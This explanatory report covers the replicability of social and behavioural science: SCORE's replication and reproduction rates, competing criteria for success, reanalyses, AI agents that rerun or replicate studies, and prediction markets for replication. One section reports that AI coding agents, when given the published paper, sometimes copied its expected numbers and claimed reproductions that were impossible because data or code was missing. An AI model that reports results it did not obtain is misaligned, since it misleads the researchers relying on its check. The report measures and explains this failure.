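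In the first phase, researchers could choose from 600 randomly selected papers and signed up for those they had the expertise and resources to test. They completed replications of 139. Teams signed up for another 63 but did not finish, in some cases because of the pandemic. No team signed up for about two-thirds of the 600. In the second phase, researchers picked 25 papers from 900 because they expected to finish replicating them in time.

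This shifted the mix of fields. Psychology supplied 24% of the sampled papers but 35% of those replicated, while political science's share fell from 14% to 9%. The larger worry is that cheap and simple studies were more likely to be chosen for replication. SCORE's organisers say such studies could arguably have either a higher or a lower replication rate. The rates in the two phases were almost identical, 49.5% and 48.0%, which is mildly reassuring, but both phases favoured feasible work.

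Each team wrote a plan, which an editor and one to three reviewers examined before the team registered it. Teams were instructed to run a "good faith" test of the original claim, so they could update a procedure if that improved the test. Teams collected new data for 98 papers, and the original authors could comment on those plans. For the other 66, teams used existing data that the original study had not used. The organisers did not invite the original authors to review these plans, because the authors could often have downloaded the data and checked the result.

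### SCORE's results

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports that 151 of 274 claims (55.1%) replicated. Counted by paper, the result was 80.8 of 164 (49.3%), with a paper counting as two-thirds of a success if two of its three tested claims replicated. The rate by claim is higher because claims from papers with many tested claims replicated somewhat more often than the rest. The rate by paper is safer to quote, since claims from the same paper tend to succeed or fail together.

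Among results that SCORE could convert to correlations, the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measurement that the other accounts for, so these medians correspond to about 6% and 1%.

| Discipline | Papers | Replicated | Median original correlation | Median replication correlation |
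|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 36 | 47.2% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Economics | 24 | 42.5% | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Education | 13 | 63.1% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Political science | 15 | 52.0% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Psychology | 58 | 49.0% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Sociology | 18 | 51.1% | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Chance alone could easily produce differences this large in replication rates (p = 0.76), and the rate for education is based on 13 papers. The rate for psychology, whose replication problems have been the most publicized, is in the middle.

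The replication rate was similar with new data (47.8%) and existing data (51.4%), but effects shrank much more with new data. The median correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.11 with new data and from 0.13 to 0.10 with existing data, where the original effects were much smaller.

SCORE's records also show what changed between particular studies and their replications. One team repeated a survey about criminal justice with a sample that was 63% White, where the original had been 78% White. The correlation was −0.18 in the original and −0.19 in the replication. Another team could not obtain the original images, so it made its own and acknowledged that the manipulation in them was slightly more obvious. It found a correlation of 0.17, compared with 0.37 in the original. The new images may explain the difference, or the original estimate may have been too high, and one pair of studies is not enough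 to tell which.

One sign that conditions matter more in SCORE than in the Many Labs projects is the number of reversed results. About 40% of SCORE's papers had a null result in the replication, and another 9.7% had a significant result in the opposite direction. If an effect does not exist, a replication should be significant in the wrong direction only 2.5% of the time. Even if none of the 164 original effects were real, that would produce about four reversals, and SCORE found 16. Some of these reversals may reflect real differences between countries or periods. Others may come from statistical models that understate uncertainty, which is a particular risk in large observational datasets.

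### Whether the replications were strong enough

SCORE's replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effect. This is the usual way to measure a replication's strength, but it uses the wrong effect size, because published effects tend to be inflated.

The median sample size was 545 in the replications and 206 in the original studies. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study of 545 people has only about 65% power, and it would need about 1,050 people to reach 90%. The medians come from different studies, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that some of SCORE's replications failed because the effects were real but too small to detect reliably.

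The standard was also lower for replications that used existing data, because teams could not enlarge those datasets. SCORE accepted these replications if they had at least 50% power to detect the full original effect, though most had much more.

### Why "replicated" has no single meaning

All the social science rates above use the usual criterion for a successful replication, which is a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. SCORE also applied 12 other criteria, and different criteria can give different results for the same pair of studies.

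In one pair, labeled d24p in SCORE's records, the original study had 109 participants and found a correlation of 0.33. The replication had 358 and found 0.18. One can compare the two estimates using their 95% confidence intervals, which are roughly the ranges of true values compatible with the data. The usual method converts a correlation *r* to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), adds and subtracts 1.96/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the sample size, and converts back. For the replication, *z* is 0.182 and the margin is 0.104, so the interval runs from 0.08 to 0.28. For the original study, it runs from 0.15 to 0.49.

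The claim replicated by two criteria and failed by a third. The replication's estimate, 0.18, is statistically significant because its interval excludes zero, and it also lies within the original study's interval. The claim failed by the criterion that the replication's interval must contain the original estimate, 0.33.

If the replicators had found the same correlation of 0.18 but had tested only 109 people, their interval would have run from −0.01 to 0.36, and two of the verdicts would have reversed.

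| Criterion | 358 participants | 109 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Significant in the original direction | Replicated | Failed |
| Replication's interval contains the original estimate | Failed | Replicated |
| Original interval contains the replication's estimate | Replicated | Replicated |

The original estimate can pass the second criterion more easily when the replication has a small sample, because the interval can be wide enough to contain almost any estimate. With a very large sample, the original estimate has to be nearly exact to pass.

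Across all the papers to which SCORE could apply each criterion, the success rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Seven of the 13 show the spread:

| Criterion | Papers that passed |
|---|---|
| Original and replication data are significant when combined | 74.8% |
| Effect is not significantly smaller than one the original study had a 33% chance of detecting | 69.3% |
| The replicators or coordinators judged it a success | 51.2% |
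| Significant in the original direction | 49.3% |
| Original interval contains the replication's estimate | 38.6% |
| Replication data favour an effect over no effect by more than ten to one | 35.5% |
| Replication's interval contains the original estimate | 28.6% |

The highest rate is too generous because it comes from combining the original and new data, and every original result was positive. If the original study of 109 people had been followed by another of 109 that found a correlation of exactly zero, the combined estimate would be 0.17 and still significant. The criteria based on intervals are harsh, since a replication can fail them even when it finds a larger effect than the original.

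Lakens (2026), in *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study*, argues that a replication should test whether researchers can make the original claim again using the original rule. If the first paper rejected "no effect" at the 5% level, the second should try to do the same. If people also relied on the size of the effect, the replicators should check whether the two sizes differ meaningfully. Lakens considers the other 11 criteria legitimate statistics for other questions, and thinks it makes no sense to take a median of all 13.

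*Replicability* (2025) rejects the original rule, arguing that knowing an effect is not exactly zero has no scientific value and that an effect should count only if it exceeds a threshold of relevance. For the walking study, that threshold might be one extra word recalled. This test is better for anyone who wants to use a finding, but most published papers don't specify how small an effect would be too small to matter, and replicators who choose the threshold afterwards can change the verdict. Lakens's rule at least tests what the original authors claimed.

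Even with a sensible criterion, two studies may be too few to tell whether a replication succeeded. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, simulated pairs of studies with features like SCORE's and found that the various criteria could not reliably identify success at typical sample sizes. The paper then reanalysed SCORE's data with methods that combine each pair while correcting for likely bias in the original. The combined estimates were much closer to the replication than to the original. Depending on the method, they ruled out "no effect" for 59.2% to 81.3% of the pairs. Many of the effects that failed SCORE's main criterion may therefore exist but be much smaller than published.

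Replicators also have analytic flexibility, because they can choose the criterion for a successful replication. Villaseñor Agúndez and Nax (2026), in *A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates*, compared 31 replication projects and found that the reported replication rate depended heavily on the criterion. They also found signs that projects selectively report results based on confidence intervals when the rates are extreme. SCORE limited this problem by judging its forecasts on significance alone and publishing the results for all 13 criteria. Villaseñor Agúndez and Nax found no overall trend towards better replication rates over time.

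### Selection of positive results and regression to the mean

SCORE tested only positive claims, as did most of the other projects. Significant results overestimate effects on average, so the effects should shrink in a second study even if every researcher was honest. Because of this regression to the mean, not all of the drop from 0.25 to 0.10 can be attributed to bad practice.

In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) calculated how often a result with a given p-value would be significant again in a study of the same size. They first used the original results from the 2015 psychology project and Camerer's two projects to estimate how true effects are distributed in each literature, correcting for selective publication.

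| Original p-value | Economics | Psychology | *Nature* and *Science* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25% | 22% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 40% | 37% | 23% |

An economics result would need a p-value below 0.00006 to have an 80% chance of replicating, and only 3 of the 18 original experiments had one that low. The actual projects had higher replication rates than those in the table, partly because they used larger samples, which raised the expected rates by 30% to 36%. When Vu and Faridani accounted for those samples, their predictions matched the outcomes well.

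They also show that publication bias need not lower these replication rates. If journals publish every significant result and no others, readers never see the null results, but the significant ones are the same as they would have been without the filter, so they replicate just as often. The filter misleads readers about how much evidence there is for a claim, but in this model low power causes the failures to replicate.

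The model leaves out p-hacking and differences between studies. It predicts well without them, so neither is needed to explain the failures, but both could still be common. In the earlier calculation, with 100 true hypotheses out of 1,000, the freedom to choose an outcome measure was enough to lower the expected replication rate to 45%. Low power and flexible analysis can produce the same rate, so researchers can't infer the cause from the rate alone.

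### What a failure shows about one claim

How much a failed replication should change anyone's mind depends on how strong the replication is and how plausible the claim was before. Vu and Faridani estimate the probability that the true effect behind an economics result with a p-value of 0.05 is close to zero, meaning that a study of the same size would detect it less than 5% of the time. Before any replication, the probability is 16%. A successful replication of the same size lowers it to 2%, but a failed one raises it only to 21%, because such a small study would probably have failed anyway. For the social science experiments in *Nature* and *Science*, the probability starts at 76% and falls to 21% after a success or rises to 82% after a failure.

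A high-powered replication is more informative. In the well-behaved field from the earlier calculation, 64% of significant findings are true. If a replication with 90% power fails, the probability that the finding is true drops to about 15%. If the effect is smaller than the replicators assumed and their real power is 65%, the probability drops only to 39%. A single failure is therefore a good reason to stop relying on a claim until someone tests it again, but it is rarely enough to call the claim false.

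A successful replication can also mislead, because it can copy a mistake from the original study. If the walkers in the memory study had learned their words in a quieter room than the sitters, every team that followed the same procedure might find the same benefit and wrongly attribute it to walking.

### What a 50% rate shows about a literature

It is tempting to conclude from SCORE that half of published claims are false. That doesn't follow, because some replications of true claims fail. Rearranging the earlier calculation, in which 2.5% of false claims replicate by chance, gives:

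share of claims that are true = (replication rate − 2.5%) / (power − 2.5%)

If the replications had 90% power, SCORE's replication rate of 49.3% implies that about 53% of the claims are true. If they had 65% power, which is plausible if many real effects are small, the figure is about 75%. SCORE's reversed results also suggest that some effects depend on where and when researchers look for them, which complicates the split into true and false claims.

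SCORE's replication rate applies only to positive, quantitative claims that were published in fairly prominent journals between 2009 and 2018 and that somebody was able to test. There is no agreed rate that a healthy field should reach. Researchers who test unlikely ideas will have more failures than those who test widely expected ones, but they may still learn more.

A reader who has only the published paper can give a positive claim of this kind about an even chance of reaching significance in a good new test. Anyone who has to act on the claim before that test should plan for an effect less than half as large as the paper reports.

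## Reanalyses of the original data by people and by AI agents

Collecting new data is the slow and expensive part of a replication, so anyone who has the original data can check a claim faster by rerunning the original analysis (reproduction) or trying a different one (reanalysis). In a large random sample of social science papers, authors had shared their data for only about a quarter. Of the papers that people could check, about half reproduced exactly. AI agents can now do much of the rerunning, but they need the same files that people do.

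### What the original data cannot reveal

If walking has no effect on memory, one laboratory in twenty will still get a significant result by luck. Its data are clean and its code is correct, so rerunning the analysis will reproduce its numbers exactly. The result will probably survive reanalysis too, because the walkers in its sample did recall more words than the sitters. Most sensible analyses will find that same difference, so showing that the claim is wrong requires testing new students.

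Reanalysis is better at catching p-hacking. If the psychologist found an effect only in next-day recall among women, someone who uses her data to test whether walking improves memory will probably compare all the students and find no effect. A failed reproduction is a more basic problem, because it means the published numbers don't follow from the data and the analysis the paper describes. Readers can't rely on those numbers until somebody explains the discrepancy.

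### SCORE's attempt to reproduce 600 papers

SCORE, the programme that replicated claims from 164 papers, also tested whether published results could be reproduced from the original data. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) drew a stratified random sample of 600 papers from the same journals and years (2009 to 2018). Data were available for 144 papers (24%). For another 38, the team found the underlying source data and could try to rebuild the dataset. Of the 143 papers it assessed from these 182, 53.6% reproduced exactly and 73.5% at least approximately.

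For a result to count as approximately reproduced, its effects had to be within 15% of the published values and its p-values within 0.05 of them. This standard is lenient near the significance threshold. If the psychologist's test statistic came out 15% smaller, her p-value would rise from 0.04 to about 0.08. Her result would no longer be significant, but it would count as approximately reproduced.

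Missing data were a bigger obstacle than wrong numbers. Miske and colleagues had no dataset for 418 of the 600 papers (70%), and they confirmed results, at least approximately, for only 105 (17.5%). If the 39 datasets they did not assess had reproduced at the same rate as those they did, the figure would have been about 22%. They could get the authors' data for 54% of papers in political science and 39% in economics, but only 3% in education.

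Their accepted manuscript, whose totals differ slightly from the published ones, also breaks down the results by the materials the team had. It counts papers in fractions because claims from the same paper can fall into different rows.

| Materials available | Papers | Reproduced exactly | At least approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' data and code | 83.2 | 75.0% | 88.1% |
| Authors' data only | 22.1 | 43.2% | 72.9% |
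| Source data only | 39.7 | 11.0% | 38.1% |

The team had to write its own code from the paper's description when the authors' code was missing, and also had to work out how the data had been prepared when their dataset was missing. Some of the failures in the bottom row are therefore probably due to the team's wrong guesses rather than errors in the papers. The table may also exaggerate the benefit of sharing code, since careful authors may be more likely to share it. But even with both data and code, the team could reproduce only 63% of papers with little more effort than pressing "run".

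### *Psychological Science*, from final data and from raw data

SCORE's papers are now at least eight years old, and journals have since asked for more sharing. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) covers more recent work in a leading psychology journal. It summarises 67 reports on 64 articles from 2024 and 2025, produced through the Institute for Replication, which organises reproductions by independent researchers. When teams started from the authors' final dataset, they fully reproduced 58.2% and partly reproduced 32.8%. When they started from the raw data, they fully reproduced only 28.4% and failed completely with 37.3%.

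Between the raw data and the final dataset, researchers exclude participants, combine questions into scales and construct variables. Raw data were fully available for only 46.3% of articles, and cleaning scripts for the same share, so many of the failures may come from missing files. But these steps are also where Gelman and Loken's forking paths begin. Outsiders can usually check the final test, but often can't check the choices that produced its data.

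About 63% of the reports found at least one coding error or inconsistency in the reported statistics. Most of these problems were minor, but about a quarter of all the reports found at least one that could have affected an estimate, its significance or its interpretation.

The teams also compared preregistrations with papers, which journals rarely do. Fifty of the 67 reports covered an article with at least one preregistered study. In 42 of these, the published analysis departed from the plan in some way, and in 17 of those 42, the authors disclosed none of the departures. The changes most often concerned the design or the scope of what the authors reported, and Brodeur and colleagues do not claim that they were improper. But in those 17 cases, a reader who relied on the paper alone would have thought that the authors had followed the plan.

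Following the plans exactly would still have left the authors some choices. More than 90% of the plans named the hypotheses, the main outcome, the sample size and the statistical model, but only a little over half listed the control variables, and fewer than half explained how the authors would clean the data. The count of deviations misses this flexibility because authors can't deviate from a plan on a point it doesn't mention.

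### Other analysts, same data

In SCORE's reanalysis study, Balázs Aczel and colleagues gave more than 450 independent researchers the data from 100 papers and asked them to test one claim from each paper in their own way. *Same Data, Divergent Results*, a summary on the economics blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), reports that only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original effect size and 57% came within 0.20, measured in Cohen's *d* (the difference between two groups in standard deviations).

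In the walking study, one standard deviation is 4 words and the original gap was 2.1 words. A reanalysis would meet the stricter standard with a gap between 1.9 and 2.3 words, and the looser one with a gap between 1.3 and 2.9 words. More than four in ten of the real reanalyses did not meet even the looser standard.

Agreement about conclusions was higher. Analysts reached the same conclusion as the original authors in 74% of the reanalyses, found the evidence inconclusive in nearly a quarter, and found an effect in the opposite direction in 2%. Analysts who rated themselves as more expert were no more likely to match the original. According to CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, experiments were 15–20% more robust than observational studies, probably because they leave analysts fewer choices.

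The average effect also fell, from 0.73 to 0.49. Effects shrink in replications partly because the original sample overstated the effect by chance. These analysts used the original sample, so the drop must come from differences in analysis. The original authors may have preferred analyses that gave bigger effects, and the new analysts, who knew each dataset less well, may have chosen cruder methods. Either way, regression to the mean may not explain all the shrinkage in SCORE's replications.

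The Institute for Replication's mass reproduction of economics and political science papers, which appeared in April 2026, had more favourable results. Under its robustness checks, 72% of significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction, close to Aczel's 74%, but the median effect was 99% of the published size, which is almost no shrinkage. One likely reason is that a robustness check often keeps most of the original analysis and changes one or two choices, while Aczel's analysts started from the claim. A mean is also more sensitive than a median to a few very large effects. The two projects' findings on expertise also differ, because the Institute's more experienced teams found less robustness.

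### Seventy-three teams and one hypothesis

Nate Breznau and colleagues gave 73 research teams identical data and asked each to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues later gave AI agents the same task. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), they report that the human teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Among the statistical models that 20 randomly chosen human teams ran, 58.5% found no significant effect, 22.1% a significant negative effect and 19.4% a significant positive one.

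The teams were answering slightly different questions, which is a better explanation for results this scattered than sampling luck, because every team had the same sample. The survey had questions on jobs, unemployment, income differences, old age, housing and health, and a team could also combine the answers into one scale. It could measure immigration by the number of immigrants in a country, the number arriving, or the change in arrivals. Those choices alone make 21 combinations, before a team chooses which countries to include or what to control for.

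The teams' written conclusions also differed, and the share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of that variation. A later reanalysis of the same data found that the teams' prior views about immigration were associated with both their choice of models and their conclusions.

If 73 careful teams can disagree this much, a critic who reanalyses a published dataset and gets a different answer shows only that the result depends on the analysis. To show that the original authors chose the wrong analysis, the critic also needs a reason to prefer the new one, ideally stated before seeing its result.

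### AI agents that rerun the authors' code

Rerunning another researcher's code is fiddly, but the result is easy to check, so the work suits AI agents. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, June 2026) tested two agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers. A typical task was to run the supplied code and report a particular coefficient. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of the papers, compared with 35.8% for Codex.

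Codex gave no usable answer on 17.8% of tasks, usually because of setup problems such as a missing software package or a file path that existed only on the original author's computer. Claude Code fixed all such problems by itself.

The test was easier than real checking because, apart from ten impossible tasks, it used only results already known to be reproducible. People had run the code three times and got identical results each time.

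The researchers also removed titles and author names from the files. On an older set of social science tasks, Claude Code and Codex both scored 100% when they could see which paper they were working on. Without titles and author names, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%. The agents may therefore have reached some of their earlier correct answers by recognising the paper rather than by running the analysis.

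In the ten impossible tasks, the data or code was missing and the right answer was that nobody could reproduce the result. Claude Code and Codex both got all ten right when they had only the files. When they also had the published paper, accuracy fell to 63.3% for Claude Code and 90.0% for Codex, because the agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper. In another test, the researchers told the agents to look for defensible analyses that came close to the published results. Accuracy on the impossible tasks was 70.0% for Claude Code and 60.0% for Codex in that test.

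Ten tasks are too few for precise rates, but this is about the worst kind of error for a checker, because the checker reports a successful reproduction when the dataset is missing. Whoever runs the check can guard against it by keeping the paper from the agent until the agent has recorded its own numbers. Claude Code's accuracy across all tasks was only about one percentage point lower without the paper.

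### When the code is missing

Most papers in SCORE's sample had no shared code. Alizadeh and colleagues tested what agents can do without the original code, using the 2014 paper by David Brady and Ryan Finnigan that had prompted the immigration study. The agents, this time Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, had to recover 72 published coefficients, and the researchers varied how much information they gave the agents. An exact match required the right odds ratio, *z*-score and significance marker.

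| What the agent received | Exact match, Claude Code | Exact match, Codex | Right sign and significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods only | under 1% | 1.1% | 68.6% (Claude Code), 77.8% (Codex) |
| Model and results | under 1% | 39.4% | over 91% for both |
| Model, results and original code | 100% | 100% | over 91% for both |

The 39.4% is an average of five very uneven Codex runs. Two matched at least 95.8% of the numbers, and the other three matched almost none. The successful runs probably happened to use the same estimation routine and rounding as the original.

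The researchers traced most of the persistent errors they inspected to details missing from Brady and Finnigan's paper and its supplement. In the 1996 survey, for example, a household income of 999,996 means that the person did not answer. An analyst has to decide how to handle these cases, how to classify the self-employment of people outside the labour force, and how to match education codes that differ between survey years. Different defensible decisions changed the sample by up to about 1,000 respondents. Brady and Finnigan's code shows which decisions they made, and without it even a more capable agent would have to guess.

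One mismatch came from an error in the paper itself, which marks a coefficient with two stars for significance even though its *z*-score of 2.458 qualifies for only one under the paper's key. A patient human could have caught this too, but people rarely look for such errors.

### AI agents that test claims on new data

Replication is harder to automate because it needs new data. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, February 2026) gave agents 39 claims that SCORE's human teams had already tested, of which 20 had replicated and 19 had not. The agents had to find suitable new data on the web, write a plan, run the analysis and decide whether the claim had replicated.

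The search for data went worst. Suitable data existed online for 19 of the studies. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 found at least one of the human team's sources for 12 of them, but found every source for only three. These counts somewhat understate its ability, because a different dataset would have counted as a miss even though it might also have been a fair test.

The researchers supplied the human teams' data for the later steps so that a bad search would not affect them. GPT-5 reached the same verdict as the humans on 30 of the 39 claims (76.9%), OpenAI's o3 on 66.7%, and GPT-5-mini on 48.7%. An agent that always answered "replicated" would have scored 51%.

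The better models went wrong when they altered an analysis while translating it into Python, departed from the plan, or misread the output. They rarely failed because their code wouldn't run. GPT-5 also agreed less with the humans when it had the data but had to write the code itself.

These models were from 2025, and newer ones are very likely better. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, August 2026) describes Faraday, a fairly small model trained specifically to replicate papers. It outscored Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on papers held out of its training. An automated judge graded the replications against an automatically generated rubric, and its grades agreed with human assessments. The scores measure how well an agent carried out a replication, not whether the paper's claim is true.

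New data are easy to get when someone else keeps collecting them, as in finance, where markets produce more every day. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) report in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* that Muravyev (2026) used a language model to reconstruct the main results of 1,328 finance articles from the underlying databases, and re-estimated the results of 1,005 of those articles on data from after the original study ended. That is about six times as many papers as SCORE replicated. But roughly half of the claims in ReplicatorBench came from experiments, and getting new data for those still requires someone to recruit people and run the study.

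### Thousands of papers at once

Schwartz and colleagues ran their own workflow on 4,452 replication packages from the top five general economics journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, or 78%. This isn't directly comparable with SCORE's much better results, because SCORE checked a few claims in each paper, while the workflow could find a discrepancy in any of an article's calculations. If an article contained 150 separate numbers, each with a 1% chance of failing to match, at least one would fail 78% of the time. The count also includes cases in which the workflow may have misread the code, and the team is still revising it.

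They also tested how much results depend on individual data points. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit of data changed at least one reported estimate by more than 100%. An estimate close to zero can easily change that much, and an article may report hundreds of estimates, so this count is less alarming than it sounds. Such a change would matter much more if it affected an article's main result.

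A smaller exercise gives some idea of how often the problems are serious. *The Economist* and the research-checking firm Refine used several AI models to check 100 papers that top economics journals had accepted in the first nine months of 2026, and a human reviewer looked over the serious errors. According to the results quoted in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026), the exercise flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, and one paper in ten had at least one grave error.

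AI models are quickly getting better at finding errors in papers. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured the share of known errors that models detect in AI-written papers evaluating public policies. The best models found about 30% of the errors in early 2025 and about 83% by February 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% on papers with a single error. The cheapest way to find half of the errors now costs about a ninetieth as much as a year earlier.

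Recall does not measure false alarms, and checking them could take up much of the time saved. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 papers contain a grave error, and that a checker catches 99% of those but also wrongly flags 20% of the sound papers. It would flag 279 papers, of which 99 would have a grave error. The 20% is invented for the example, but with any checker that has a similar rate, somebody would have to sort through many accusations, most of them wrong, before anyone could fairly correct or retract a paper.

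### What still needs people

Running code and comparing its output with a table already takes little work, at least when the package is complete, but deciding what a mismatch means takes more. Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University, whose experiment Cowen also quotes, found that in economic theory AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw but can't yet reliably replace human judgement in finding one. This is compatible with the 99% recall, because Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott scored models against a fixed list of error types in empirical work, while a theoretical argument can go wrong in a way that nobody has listed.

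People also have to decide whether a new dataset tests the same claim and whether a different analysis is a better one. More computing power makes it possible to run a thousand analyses of the immigration data, but running them doesn't settle which definition of immigration the hypothesis was about.

Documentation is a more ordinary problem, and authors have to supply much of it themselves. In the *Psychological Science* project, 16 of the 67 packages had a README file (a plain-language guide to the contents) that the teams considered clear, and the teams fully reproduced 14 of those from the final data. They fully reproduced only about half of the rest, and an unclear README was no better than none. Brodeur and colleagues point out that people who write clear guides probably also write cleaner code, so the guides may not explain the whole difference.

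Some of the gaps can be found without AI. Metacheck, a free tool described in The 20% Statistician's *Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck* (2026), can use ordinary rules to look for files that the code loads but that were not shared, paths that work only on one computer, and reported values that the shared code never calculates. An author could run it before submission, while she still remembers what the codes in her data mean.

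Brodeur and colleagues want journals to ask for the full package while a paper is under revision, when authors have the strongest reason to fix problems in the package. They also recommend repositories that keep permanent versions. Most packages in their sample were in ordinary OSF project storage, where authors can still edit files, and some seemed to have changed after publication. A team that finds a discrepancy in such a package can't tell whether it was there when the journal accepted the paper.

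## Forecasts of which claims will replicate

No one will ever try to replicate most published claims, but researchers have tried with several hundred, and people can already use those results to estimate which other claims would replicate. Researchers who bet on replications predict the result correctly about 70% of the time. Some early automated forecasts did about as well, but in newer tests on a wider range of claims, automated forecasts have done little or no better than guessing.

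### How a replication market works

Suppose a team is about to replicate the walking study. A prediction market sells a contract that pays $1 if the replication succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the contract costs 40 cents and a trader thinks the chance of success is 60%, she expects to gain 20 cents on each one she buys. Her purchases raise the price, and a more doubtful trader can push it back down by betting on failure. When trading closes, the organisers treat the last price as the group's estimate, so 45 cents means a 45% chance of success.

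These markets are too small for every buyer to find a seller, so a program quotes a price and adjusts it after each trade. Under the usual formula, a trader who wants to raise the price from *p* to *q* must buy *b* × [ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) − ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))] contracts, where the organisers choose *b*. If *b* is 100, moving the price from $0.50 to $0.60 takes about 41 contracts, which cost $22. Moving it from $0.90 to $0.95 takes about 75 contracts, which cost $69, so extreme prices require traders with strong convictions.

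A prediction market price is only roughly the probability that a claim will replicate, because it also depends on how much money the optimists and pessimists have. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) consider interpreting prices as probabilities reasonably robust when traders start with equal funds and make small bets.

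### The early markets

Dreber and colleagues gave psychology researchers $100 each to trade on 44 of the studies that the 2015 psychology project was repeating, but barred them from betting on replications they were running themselves. For the 41 replications finished in time, the final market price correctly predicted the result (above 50 cents for success, below for failure) in 29 cases (71%). When surveyed before trading, the same researchers were right 58% of the time. *Prediction Markets of Replicability*, a post on the blog Replication Index, objected that the markets did not significantly outperform a rule of always betting on failure, which would have been right for the 25 of 41 replications (61%) that failed.

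The prices can also be used to estimate the prior in Ioannidis's formula. Dreber and colleagues worked backwards from each price, using the power of the original study and the replication, to the probability that the claim was true. The median was 9% before the original study and 56% after its significant result. Both figures are probably too high, because the traders expected 55% of the studies to replicate and only 39% did.

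*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled the forecasts for 103 findings from four replication projects. The markets were right 73% of the time and the surveys 66%. Traders were again too hopeful, with an average price of 63 cents when 49% of the findings replicated. Low prices were much more reliable than high ones. Only three of the 31 findings priced below 50 cents replicated, while about a third of the others failed. About two-thirds of the improvement in the prices' accuracy came within the first hour of trading.

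A newer study, *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026), had weaker results. The market and the survey each predicted 18 of the 28 outcomes correctly (64%). Predicting success every time would have been correct for 16.

### How much of this is the p-value

Traders could use the paper, the replication plan and their knowledge of the field. Gordon and colleagues found that 74% of findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. At those rates, someone who predicted replication from that threshold alone would have been right about 73% of the time, the same as the markets.

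Trading also did not improve forecasts for a set of early pandemic studies. According to *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, the organisers set each market's opening price from the original p-value. The opening prices classified 76% of the claims correctly and the final prices 69%, a difference of only about two claims.

Forecasters have much less information when a claim has no earlier result. In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, researchers bet on 22 hypotheses that were about to get their first test, and showed little ability to predict the results.

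### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each forecast and its outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower scores are better. Unlike a count of right and wrong calls, it distinguishes a forecast of 51% from one of 99%.

Suppose a forecaster gives the walking claim an 80% chance of replicating and another claim a 40% chance. If walking replicates and the other claim fails, her errors are 0.2 and 0.4, and her score is the average of their squares, 0.10. If the results had gone the other way, she would have scored 0.50. Someone who says 50% for both claims is off by 0.5 on each whatever happens, and so scores 0.25. Anyone can do this without reading about the claims, so 0.25 is the score to beat.

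A forecaster also gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she thinks a claim has a 70% chance of replicating and says so, her expected score is 0.21, where lower is better. If she says 100%, it is 0.30.

A good score requires both ranking and calibration. Ranking means giving higher probabilities to the claims that replicate than to those that don't. Calibration means that the probabilities match how often claims replicate, so about 70% of the claims given a 70% chance do. Suppose a forecaster correctly sorts claims into a strong half, of which 70% replicate, and a weak half, of which 30% do. If she forecasts 70% and 30%, she scores 0.21. If she forecasts 95% and 5% instead, she scores 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by forecasting 50% for every claim. Forecasting 50% throughout is well calibrated in this example, because half of all the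 claims replicate, but it doesn't rank them.

Researchers use the AUC to measure only how well forecasts rank claims. It is the probability that a randomly chosen claim that replicated had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that failed, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Vu and Faridani tested their model, which uses only the original test statistics, against the markets on 70 studies. The model scored 0.216 and the markets scored 0.220. The difference is tiny, but the model costs almost nothing to run. Both scores are much closer to 0.25 than to zero.

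### SCORE's forecasts by people and machines

SCORE produced forecasts on a far larger scale. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, Mody and colleagues (2026) report two efforts to collect human forecasts, covering 3,000 papers. Replication Markets used paid surveys and prediction markets, while the repliCATS project had groups discuss each claim and then combined their estimates mathematically. Both had a median AUC of 0.76. Median accuracy was 73% for the markets and 68% for the discussion groups.

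Only 37 high-powered replications were available to check these forecasts. With so few, an accuracy of 73% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

SCORE's automated systems did worse. *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* (Rajtmajer and colleagues, 2026) describes three systems designed to predict the experts' assessments. They matched the overall distribution of those assessments modestly well, but could not distinguish the claims that replicated from those that did not.

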